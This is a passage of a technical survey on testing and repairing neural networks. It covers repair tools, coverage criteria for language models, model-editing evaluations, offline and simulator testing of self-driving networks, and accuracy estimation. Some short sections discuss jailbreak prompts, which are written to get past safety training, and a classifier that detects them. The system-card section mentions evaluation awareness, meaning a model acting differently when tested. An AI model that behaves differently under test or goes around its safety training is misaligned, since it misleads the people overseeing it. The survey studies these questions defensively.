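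*NeuRecover* reports a similar comparison for nine pairings of a network and a dataset. Retraining corrected more mistakes and gave higher accuracy in all nine. NeuRecover had the lower break rate in six, but in seven it left the network less accurate than before the repair. Its developers suspected that a search might do better when used to correct one type of failure. In six such tests, retraining again corrected more of the target mistakes, but NeuRecover's break rate was four to eleven times lower. The bank might therefore choose NeuRecover if it cared more about avoiding new errors than about fixing crossed sevens.

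The same paper also reports how many test images switched between correct and incorrect classification during the last of ten training passes. For one CIFAR-10 network, that pass corrected 477 images and broke about 488, so accuracy did not improve. Yet this ordinary training had a repair rate of 25%, higher than the 16.7% NeuRecover achieved on the finished network. A fully trained network would change less from one pass to the next, but some of the apparent repair after retraining may still be the ordinary instability of training.

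Fine-tuning did worse on the collision-avoidance network that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired with a proof. The provable repair broke none of the 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly, but fine-tuning broke 650 and had not finished after 78 minutes. A more cautious version of fine-tuning, which changed one layer, penalised large changes and stopped early, broke less than 1%. When applied to either of the last two layers, it also removed every violation tested outside the repair set, which the provable repair had not. But it could not guarantee correct behaviour on the repair set, where it left between 10 and 50 violations among the sampled points, up from three.

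The most recent comparison uses a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the design behind today's language models. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) set 18 repair targets, such as all the images of one class that the network confused with another. Their search-based tool, RepTran, corrected an average of 74.7% of the target mistakes on new images, compared with 17.1% for Arachne. Much of this gap arises because RepTran could change 472 weights, while Arachne could change an average of 11. When both tools could change the same number of weights, RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher in only one of eight comparisons.

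The targets were also very small. RepTran's best repair rate, 95.2%, came from correcting 20 of 21 images, and the same repair caused errors on about 82 of the 9,118 images that the network had classified correctly. In the worst case, it corrected about 12 of 13 target images and caused about 490 new errors. The repairs may also have corrected mistakes outside the target, which the repair rate doesn't count, so accuracy may have fallen by less than these figures suggest. Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable. It could be reasonable for a bank if all 13 target errors were expensive, but not if each of the 490 new errors cost about as much.

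The researchers also fine-tuned the same part of the network until the network classified every repair image correctly. On average, this corrected 10% more of the target mistakes than RepTran did, broke 20% more of the correct answers and took 84% less time. They attribute the speed to overfitting, which means fitting the repair images too closely to do well on others. That explanation is hard to accept, because fine-tuning's higher repair rate was measured on images not used for the repair. Two of the 18 targets account for the whole increase in broken answers, and fine-tuning broke fewer answers than RepTran on ten of the targets.

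## Do these methods work on language models?

A digit reader chooses one of ten labels, but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token by itself. Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from 2023, has 32 blocks and about 7 billion weights.

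Correctness is harder to define for text. Suppose the bank adds a chatbot, and a customer asks when a branch closes. "At five", "5 pm" and "It's open until 17:00" could all be right, while "5 pm, or noon on Fridays" could be right about most days and wrong about Fridays. A single label can't serve as the test oracle, so testers have to compare wordings or have people or another language model judge the answers.

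### Counting neurons in a transformer

Coverage is harder to define too. A neuron in the digit reader has one output per image, but a neuron in a transformer has one per token, so a 200-token question produces 200 values and the tester has to decide which ones count. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the input tokens. If a neuron's output is 10 on one token and 0 on the other 199, its average is 0.05, so it will probably count as inactive. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token of the question, because the model has not processed the whole question until that point.

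Some criteria are impractical for models with very large training sets. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal values for 8,000 questions, which they put at 0.0002% of the training data. They therefore dropped every criterion that needs each neuron's range or activation traces from the training data, including multisection, boundary and surprise coverage. Ren and colleagues kept multisection and boundary coverage, but they fine-tuned their models for single tasks on much smaller training sets.

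### Mistakes or just new text?

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria. These were neuron coverage, multisection coverage, the two boundary criteria, two versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage, which measures the share of connections where the tests show one neuron influencing another. Their models ranged from BERT, with 110 million weights, to a Llama model with 7 billion. Four tasks were classification, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and the other two were translation and summarisation.

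They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 adversarial texts, with small changes that made the model's answer wrong, or 5,000 noisy texts, with similar changes that left the answer right. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. The noisy texts are just as new to the model as the adversarial ones but cause no mistakes, so they provide the control that the early image experiments lacked.

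Noisy texts raised coverage almost as much as adversarial texts did. In decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, strong activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with noisy texts and 22.6 with adversarial ones. On average, Ren and colleagues report that adversarial texts added 0.32% more coverage than noisy texts in their summary and 0.28% more in their detailed results, while the rounded values in their table give a difference of about 0.23 percentage points. By any of these figures, the increase from noisy texts was at least 95% of the increase from adversarial texts.

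Many of the small differences were statistically significant, so mistakes may be weakly reflected in neuron activity. In the clearest case, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 in decoder-only models rose by 4.1 points with adversarial texts and 1.9 with noisy ones. But an attack keeps altering a text until the answer changes, so adversarial texts may contain more alterations, which could explain the larger rise.

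Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues tested this with a ranking of suites adapted from Yuan and colleagues. The 5,000 original texts should score highest, followed by a larger suite made from a few of those texts and slightly altered copies of them, and then by a suite of only 5,000 such texts. The expected order held in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model on the classification tasks, and in 44 of 55 with the generation tasks included. Comparing only the two suites of 5,000 texts is fairer because they are the same size. The varied suite scored higher in 30 of the 33 classification cases and tied in the other three, where coverage was already above 99%.

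They also compared 2,500 texts with one label, 5,000 with the same label, and 5,000 split evenly between two labels. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. This has little practical value for a classifier, since a tester can check label balance more easily by counting the predicted labels.

The last experiment used coverage to guide a search for adversarial texts. Random alterations, such as synonyms and changes of tense, produced 1,589 adversarial texts out of 10,000. The guided versions kept any text that raised coverage and altered it again. Neuron coverage alone produced 1,604, boundary coverage 1,815, strong activation coverage 1,801, and all three together 2,045. Combining all three raised the share of adversarial texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, which matches the 4.56-point increase reported in the paper's abstract. The introduction reports 3.35%, which matches none of these results.

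The increase from 1,589 to 2,045 is 29%, which is more than the "slight" increase Ren and colleagues describe. Coverage may not be the cause, however, because the guided search adds new alterations to texts it has already altered, while the unguided version seems to alter only the original texts. The computing time was also unequal, since guidance by all three criteria took about four minutes on the classification tasks and over two hours on the generation tasks.

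### Coverage and jailbreaks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training. Zhou and colleagues measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary questions on four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion weights, then added 500 prompts of various kinds. These are the average relative increases in the attention layers:

| Prompts added | Neuron coverage | Top-k neuron coverage | Top-k patterns |
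|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the ordinary questions | 3.2% | 7.5% | 33.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | 6.2% | 11.3% | 24.6% |
| Jailbreak attempts | 15.2% | 17.4% | 33.0% |

Adding jailbreak attempts raised neuron coverage nearly five times as much as adding rewordings. Top-k patterns did not distinguish the two. Nearly every prompt produced its own pattern, so adding 500 prompts of either kind to the existing 1,500 raised the number of patterns by about a third. The increase in neuron coverage also depended on the layer, and jailbreak attempts raised it by only 3.0% in the feed-forward layers.

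Jailbreak attempts often use unusual templates, and the experiment had no harmless prompts in the same style for comparison. Coverage also rose in the two of the four models that had no safety training to get around, and one of these, Pythia-12B, had the largest rise in neuron coverage, at 24.1%. Zhou and colleagues mention the templates as a possible reason for the results on these two models. The same explanation could apply to the other two, and Ren and colleagues' results with noisy texts make that more likely.

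Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreak attempts from the number of active neurons in each block. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% across three models and six collections of prompts. This is useful evidence that a model's neurons respond differently to known kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that coverage can be used to judge a test suite. The classifier decides whether a single prompt resembles earlier attacks, while a coverage criterion should reveal whether a whole set of prompts leaves important behaviour untested. For example, a thousand jailbreak attempts could all set off the classifier and raise coverage without testing whether the bank's chatbot gives the right interest rate.

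A detector itself needs testing, especially for false alarms. For Llama-2-7B, this one wrongly flagged 8.6% of 817 harmless questions from a collection it had not trained on. If the bank's chatbot received 100,000 questions a day, 100 of them attacks, the same rate would produce about 8,600 false alarms.

### Editing a fact as a repair

Model editing is a form of repair for language models. It aims to make a model give a specified new answer to a question by changing or adding a few weights, without retraining the whole model. According to *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), researchers usually check whether the model gives the new answer when asked directly, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. These checks correspond roughly to efficacy, generalisation and drawdown.

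In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 19,249 such tests, called QAEdit, from ordinary question-answering datasets. In one test, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the new answer is "Horacio Coppola". The reworded question is who her spouse was, and the unrelated question is when a clock tower in London was built.

Yang and colleagues tried six editing methods. ROME and MEMIT look for the weights that hold a fact and calculate a change to them. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model, and MEND trains a second network to predict suitable changes. GRACE and WISE store the new knowledge in added parameters, much like the patches for image classifiers. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96% for methods like these. When Yang and colleagues used the six methods to correct Llama-2-7B's wrong answers and tested the results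 realistically, the average success rate was 38.5%.

Average success also fell under realistic testing on two established benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on one and from 96.5% to 55.7% on the other, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

### How the tests inflated success

Earlier evaluations used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens while it answers. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", each word is one token, and the model's first word is "Marie". The test marks that word wrong but then replaces it with "Wilhelm", so the model easily continues with "Conrad" and "Röntgen" and scores two out of three. In real use, nobody would have replaced "Marie", and the user would probably have read "Marie Curie".

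The tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. One edited model was supposed to answer "April 1st" but wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which would count as correct because only the first two words were checked.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above:

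| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

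The paper's abstract highlights teacher forcing, but cutting off the answer inflated success more for every method except GRACE. Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's success by 7.9 points, and letting the model finish its answer lowered it by 22.7. GRACE had already failed on most questions once instructions came before them, apparently because it tied each edit to one exact form of the question.

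The last row may make the results look slightly worse than they are. Some models gave the right answer and then kept repeating it, and the repetition is easy to trim. Others added irrelevant or false statements, which trimming can't reliably remove because in real use nobody knows where the correct part ends. Reporting the two problems separately would show how much of the damage trimming could undo.

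Some newer work has adopted only part of the correction. In *HoReN* (2026), the model continues from its own tokens, but the test still fixes the answer's length to that of the target and scores the share of matching tokens, so the larger source of inflated scores remains for most methods. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a test that is harder to pass by repeating words. The test combines the question and the new answer into a statement and asks the model whether it is true, so the correct reply no longer contains the edited words. The results supported the paper's claim that editing makes the model output the new words without taking enough account of meaning.

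### After a thousand edits

The bank's interest rates and opening hours keep changing, so its chatbot would need one edit after another. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in sequence to each of three models and then tested all the edits under realistic conditions. Models edited with FT-M, the fine-tuning method, still gave the new answer 40.5% of the time on average. The paper reports an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but the results in its table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%.

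FT-M led, but it scored only 0.4% to 20.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE scored 100% on unrelated questions but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

Applying the edits in batches didn't solve the problem. MEMIT worked best when it made all its changes at once, but it and the other two methods that can handle batches all stayed below 30% after 1,000 edits. A smaller experiment with MEMIT showed why sequences of edits are difficult. Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches and retested the earlier batches each time. New edits disrupted old ones, and each batch worked less well than the one before.

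Later studies have found similar damage with longer sequences of edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods deteriorated badly over 4,000 edits, and *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) found that models edited with earlier methods often produced incoherent text after 5,000 to 15,000 edits. Each paper presents a new method that holds up better. The methods' own developers produced these results, so an independent test with full-length answers would be more convincing.

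A model that passes all three usual checks may still have lost other abilities. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five pairings of a model and an editing method. In three of the pairings, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Edit success remained at 100%, and the check on unrelated facts showed nothing unusual.

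Anand also looked for damage that an exam would miss. Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and have to choose between a document and what they remember. For facts that nobody had edited, Anand measured

M = log P(the alternative answer) − log P(the remembered answer),

after showing the model a passage. If the passage supports the alternative and the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, M is log 8, or about 2.1, so the model favours the passage. A value near zero means that it is undecided. A reliable model should make few mistakes when M is far from zero in either direction.

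One cautious form of fine-tuning left the model's exam score unchanged at 62.75%, but made M a much less reliable indicator of which decisions were right. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect. When Anand gave the models a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after the cautious fine-tuning and 45.4% after MEMIT. The test was deliberately harder than real searches, which don't always return conflicting documents, and the main comparison used only 174 facts. On a second model, the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits. Still, the results show that a repair can cause harm that neither an exam nor a few unrelated questions would reveal. A bank whose rates change every week could avoid the edits by letting the chatbot look the rates up, provided it can still tell a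 current document from an old one.

### What developers of leading models report

Developers of the leading models describe their safety tests in terms of behaviour. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests taken from real use and on requests from people who tried to provoke unsafe answers. It reported that the model gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests from real use make a more realistic test than invented ones, but OpenAI chose difficult ones, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use.

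According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. One complication is that a model might recognise a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and then behave differently than it does in use. Image classifiers don't have this problem, and a larger test suite wouldn't remove it.

Anthropic relies partly on comparisons between models to assess alignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new worrying tendencies and notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. For Fable 5, Anthropic cited an automated assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that looked for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse. The company expected similar results for Fable 5 because both use the same underlying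 model. This inference is reasonable for the model's tendencies, but a product also includes safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, describes Fable and Mythos as two forms of one model with different levels of safeguards, so the same request can lead to different outcomes in each.

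## Do results from models and simulators hold in complete systems?

A network's output usually passes through other parts of a system before it has any effect. If a network misreads a digit on a cheque, for example, the bank's software could catch the mistake by comparing the figures with the amount written in words. In a self-driving car, a mistake also changes the network's next input, because a car that has steered too far left then photographs the road from further left. Tests of the network alone can therefore count harmless mistakes and miss small ones that add up.

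Running the whole car in a simulator avoids that problem, but the same test might give a different result in another simulator or on a real road.

### How small steering errors add up

Suppose a network steers a car at 30 km/h and receives 20 images a second, so the car travels about 42 cm between images. If one wrong output makes the car point 2.5° too far left until the next image, it moves 1.8 cm sideways (0.42 m × sin 2.5°). If the next output makes it point 2.5° too far right, it returns to its line. Errors that alternate like this never take the car more than 2 cm off course. But if every output makes the car point 2.5° too far left, it is 98 cm off course after 54 images, or 2.7 seconds.

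The average size of the error is 2.5° in both cases. Offline tests often use this average, which doesn't depend on the direction or order of the errors.

The example also underestimates the effect of the network's error, because a car whose front wheels stay turned keeps changing direction. A car with axles 2.7 m apart and its wheels held 2.5° off would, by simple geometry, be about 4 m to the side after 2.7 seconds. An error of 0.6° would move it one metre. However, a good network may steer the car back if it drifts. Tests on stored images can't show whether it would, because the images don't change in response to the network's output.

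### Offline and online tests of the same networks

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline and online testing on three steering networks from a public competition. The researchers generated 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, varying 32 features such as weather and road shape. In the offline test, a network received a fixed sequence of images from the scenario and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5°. In the online test, it steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane.

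| Network | Passed both | Failed online only | Failed offline only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The verdicts disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios. Offline testing missed 150 of the 224 online failures. In one scenario the error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. By contrast, 74 of the 76 offline failures were also online failures, so a large offline error was a reliable warning. (The warning is less impressive than it looks, because 83% of all the online runs failed.)

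Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the failures that offline testing missed to accumulating errors, but the 2.5° error limit probably contributed. They chose this limit because an error of that size would carry the car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds, which matches the straight-line calculation above. If the networks' angles are those of the front wheels, a limit near 0.6° would be more appropriate, and offline testing would have caught more failures. They say a limit of 1.25° leads to the same conclusion, but that is still about twice 0.6°.

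Averaging errors over a whole drive can also hide a failure, because a car may drive well for a minute and go wrong in the last three seconds. Researchers later repeated the comparison with two of the network designs on a small test track, measuring errors only in the three seconds before each failure. In simulation, offline testing missed 2 of 36 failures this way, whereas averaging over whole drives missed more than half. On a small physical car, offline and online testing gave the same verdict in 83% of cases for one network and 86% for the other.

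The gap between model and system may therefore be smaller than the first experiment suggested. However, the new comparison used images from drives that had already failed, which a developer would not have before an online test. All of the failed drives and none of the successful ones had corrupted images, for example with added fog, so a test that only detected corruption would also have matched the online results.

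Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to identify when developers could safely skip the online test. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting whether offline and online results would agree was right 71% of the time, which is too low to rely on.

Rankings based on stored images are also doubtful. On a recorded drive on real roads, Chauffeur had the largest average error of the three networks, at 1.4° compared with 0.9° for Autumn and 1.0° for Komanda. But in the 90 simulated scenarios it failed least often, both offline and online, although the online difference was small, with 72 failures against 76 for each of the others. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) mentions an earlier finding that two networks with similar offline errors can differ substantially in how well they drive. Several of the coverage experiments described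 earlier counted steering errors on single images, so they cannot show which test suites would expose a crash.

### The same test in two simulators

Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) point out in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* that research on testing autonomous systems often relies only on simulation. The choice of simulator can then determine the result.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every scenario, one pedestrian crossed a straight street from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to look for collisions and near misses. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. A scenario counted as unsafe if it led to a collision or near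 miss and PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian.

The totals were nearly equal, with 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. Only 78 of PreScan's 229 unsafe scenarios (34%) were still unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 of the others, PeVi detected the pedestrian, and in 106 the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. Of Pro-SiVIC's 236 unsafe scenarios, 212 (90%) were still unsafe in PreScan.

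Two simulators can therefore disagree substantially even when their totals are similar. Of the 400 scenarios found in PreScan, 57% were unsafe in PreScan and 29% in Pro-SiVIC. Some drop is expected, because the search keeps the scenarios that are most extreme in the simulator where it runs, and a slight difference in how a pedestrian moves will usually make them less extreme in another. That doesn't by itself explain why the drop was so much larger in one direction than in the other. The experiment also doesn't show which simulator is more realistic, since it included no real car.

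Borg and colleagues also used each simulator's results to try to work out when PeVi fails. The two sets of results agreed only that it fails when the car is going fast. In both simulators, every scenario at 72 km/h or more was unsafe. The results differed at low speeds. The search in PreScan found no collisions or near misses below 36 km/h, so an engineer using only that simulator might have thought slow driving was safe.

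The finding that this kind of search can expose failures also held in both simulators. Changing the simulator therefore affected individual failures and failure rates more than it affected broad conclusions about a method or strong causes of failure.

Running the same test twice in a simulator can give different results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1% and 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky, meaning that their verdicts changed between runs. The share depended on how failure was defined. *SensoDat* (2024) mentions the same problem with drones, whose behaviour differed between simulations as well as between simulation and reality.

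Flaky tests can make a useless repair seem to work. Suppose 30 of 1,000 tests each have a 50% chance of passing on any run, and a developer runs every test once before and once after a repair that changes nothing. About seven or eight tests will fail before and pass after, so the repair will seem to have fixed them. It will seem to have broken about as many others. Running each test several times would reveal the problem but multiply the testing time.

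Another remedy is to compare simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a framework called digital siblings, which generates tests in two simulators, combines the results and gives priority to tests on which both simulators agree. This should reduce false alarms. But if only one simulator models wet brakes properly, a failure caused by wet brakes will appear only in that simulator and get lower priority.

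### From the simulator to a small car

To compare simulation with reality, Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale model car, on an 11-metre indoor track. They built a simulated copy of the car and the track and matched the camera, speed and steering range. They trained three network designs on laps driven by a person, and each network completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

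Next, they altered the camera images while the networks were driving. They used 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. They also tried adversarial patterns designed to push the steering in one direction. They ran each combination for one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track, 642 laps in total.

The table shows the results for corrupted images. Each network drove 95 laps with these images in each setting. Severity ranges from 0 for a successful lap to 15 for a car that leaves the track at the start and cannot return.

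| Network | Failed laps, simulator | Failed laps, physical car | Average severity, simulator | Average severity, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 57 | 66 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Chauffeur | 63 | 68 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Epoch | 77 | 72 | 9.2 | 9.4 |

The networks ranked in the same order in the simulator and on the physical track, and reducing the image resolution did the least harm to every network in both. The overall failure rate was also similar, at 69% in the simulator and 72% on the physical track. But the car left the track and couldn't return on 53% of laps in the simulator, compared with 67% on the physical track. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation caused DAVE-2 to fail 8 of 15 laps in the simulator and 14 of 15 on the physical track.

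Individual results were less reliable. Severity was the same in 165 of the 285 pairs of laps (58%), higher on the physical car in 76, and higher in the simulator in 44.

Adversarial patterns were less effective on the physical car than in the simulator. They made Chauffeur fail 8 of 12 laps in the simulator but none on the track, and no attack was more effective on the track. As with corruptions, the models ranked in the same order of severity in both settings, but the order was different for attacks. DAVE-2 was affected least by corrupted images and most by attacks.

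Sixteen of the 36 results did not match between the simulator and the track, so Stocco and colleagues go too far in concluding that developers can rely on simulation alone to test for adversarial attacks. A developer who trusted the simulator would have been cautious, but might have wasted time on a weakness in Chauffeur that never appeared on the track.

Two features of the design probably lowered the agreement. The researchers trained separate networks for the simulator and the physical car, so differences in results could come from the networks as well as the setting. They also drove only one lap for each combination. If the physical car's result would often change on a second lap, no simulator could match it much better.

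On the undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars, but the cars' positions on the track differed. The physical car took a less smooth path, perhaps because of noisy images and the delay before its wheels responded. Someone who compared only the networks' steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

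The simulator was more useful for deciding what to test on the track. Of 86 laps that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty during each simulated lap by switching off random neurons and recording how much its outputs varied. Physically testing only the 42 more uncertain laps would have found 21 of the 25 failures. They say this avoids about half the physical tests with "just 5%" missed failures, but that percentage is the 4 missed failures divided by all 86 tests. Those 4 are 16% of the 25 failures.

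### Full-size cars and realistic images

A test with a model car at 5 km/h on an empty track leaves out traffic, weather and most of the physics of a heavy vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) examined 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Full-size vehicles appeared in 76 of them, and small vehicles or robots in nine. For example, Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle.

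Even so, most of this research gives little evidence about whether a safety verdict would hold. The most common measurements, used in 107 studies, compared sensor data or perception, such as how well a network detects objects in simulated and real images. Even if a simulated camera image closely matches a real one, the car might not brake in time. Only 34 studies measured collisions, near misses or other safety outcomes.

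Researchers can also combine simulation with physical testing. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car responds to simulated surroundings, so the test uses real brakes and steering without putting anyone in the car's path. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 28 studies that used this approach with a car on the road. They point out that using real equipment does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests would produce the same result.

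Image translation aims to make simulated scenes look real. One method, CycleGAN, learns from simulated and real images without needing matching pairs. Stocco and colleagues used it to estimate where their physical car was on the track. They translated simulated images in which the car's exact position was known, and trained a network to predict the position from the translated images. On 6,638 real images, the network's average error was 2.3 cm, about 4% of the road's width. The translation had therefore preserved the car's position well, at least on that track.

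Newer work often uses diffusion models. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2025) combines them with a physics-based simulator to add driving conditions that the simulator lacks. It compares three techniques that edit an image according to an instruction or repaint parts of it. In the 2026 survey, 14 studies used diffusion models and 12 used GANs, the family that includes CycleGAN.

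A more realistic image is not always a better test, because translation can move a lane marking or remove a pedestrian, which changes the correct action, just as a generated digit can turn into a different digit. To show that translation helps, researchers would need to check whether failures on translated images recur on real roads more often than failures on the original simulated images.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested unaltered simulated images by matching 92 simulated sequences with similar stretches of a real recorded drive and comparing the networks' average errors. The difference was at most 2.5° in 96% of cases for Autumn, 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones, but 2.5° is a generous tolerance for networks whose average error on the recorded drive was about 1°. For Chauffeur, the average difference was 2.0°,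 larger than its average error on that drive.

Simulators are still necessary despite these gaps. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers.

### Estimating accuracy in use from a few labels

Developers of many systems don't need simulation because they can collect inputs from the place where the system runs. The main expense is then labelling those inputs correctly. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that buys a network to judge whether tumours in MRI scans are malignant. The hospital's patients and scanners may differ from those in the training data, and confirming a single label can require a biopsy.

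Operational testing estimates a network's accuracy in use from a limited number of labelled field inputs. If the true accuracy is p and the hospital labels n scans at random, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

With an accuracy of 90% and 100 labels, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Halving it takes 400 labels.

Choosing the inputs well can reduce this number. Suppose the bank can divide its customers' digits into neat ones, which make up 80%, and messy ones. The network reads the neat digits with 98% accuracy and the messy ones with 58%, so its overall accuracy is 90%. If the bank labels exactly 80 neat and 20 messy digits, the sample can no longer contain too many messy digits by chance. This reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by 28%.

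Li and colleagues grouped inputs by the network's confidence. They put the 80% with the highest confidence in one group and split the rest into two groups of 10%. They used only 20% of the labels on the high-confidence group, assuming it would contain few mistakes. For networks trained on correct digit labels, the variance was 20% to 38% of that from random sampling. For networks trained with some labels swapped, such as 8 and 0, it was about three to four times that from random sampling.

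The arithmetic explains the failure. The variance of a grouped estimate is

Σ (group's share of inputs)² × (variance within the group) / (labels spent on the group).

If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, every group has the same variance, and the estimate's variance is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling. The method therefore works worst when a network is confidently wrong in its new setting, which is the problem the hospital most needs to detect.

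Li and colleagues therefore developed another method, which uses the neurons in the network's last hidden layer:

1. Run all the unlabelled field inputs through the network, divide each neuron's output range into 20 sections and record how often the outputs fall in each section.
2. Pick 30 inputs at random.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five more inputs, and keep the group that brings the sample's frequencies closest to those of all the field inputs.
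4. Repeat step 3 until the sample is as large as the labelling budget allows.
5. Label the sample and use the share of correct answers as the estimate.

The sections resemble those of multisection coverage, but the sample has to match how often each section occurs in use, not just reach as many sections as possible. Labelling the most uncertain inputs first would make the network look worse than it is.

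In 20 experiments on digits, photographs and steering, the variance was 37.5% to 70.8% of that from random sampling. On average, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. It helped least with a digit network that was already 98.7% accurate. The method also worked on the networks trained with swapped labels, where grouping by confidence had failed.

The "field" inputs in these experiments were standard test sets, some with altered brightness, blocked areas or lower resolution, so the saving could differ for a hospital's scans. A precise estimate of overall accuracy can also hide a rare problem. If crossed sevens make up 0.5% of a bank's digits, a representative sample of 180 digits will contain about one crossed seven.

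### Checking a repair in use

The driving experiments above did not test repaired networks, but their results suggest how to check a repair. The bank could run the old and repaired networks on the same incoming digits while still using the old one's answers. It would need labels only for the digits on which the two networks disagree, because the repair did not change the answer on the others. In the earlier example of 5,000 fresh digits, the repair corrected 60 errors and caused 40 new ones. Labelling those 100 digits, plus any that the two networks misread in different ways, would show that accuracy rose by exactly 0.4 percentage points on this sample.

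This shortcut doesn't work for a car. If a repaired network steers differently from the old one on a single image, the two cars will photograph different scenes from then on, so each network needs its own test drives.

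## Do engineers use these methods, and what do standards require?

Interviews suggest that few engineers use the repair tools researchers have built. The studies are small and none used a random sample, so they are better evidence of why engineers avoid these tools than of how many do.

### Doubts about repair

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from various fields about testing networks that keep changing. Three of the same researchers later ran the comparison of 16 repair methods, and their paper draws on the interviews to give two reasons why companies don't adopt such methods. Developers doubt the published results because researchers tested the methods on different data and sometimes used test images for the repair. Developers also fear that a repair will make a network less robust, less fair,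 or wrong on inputs it used to get right.

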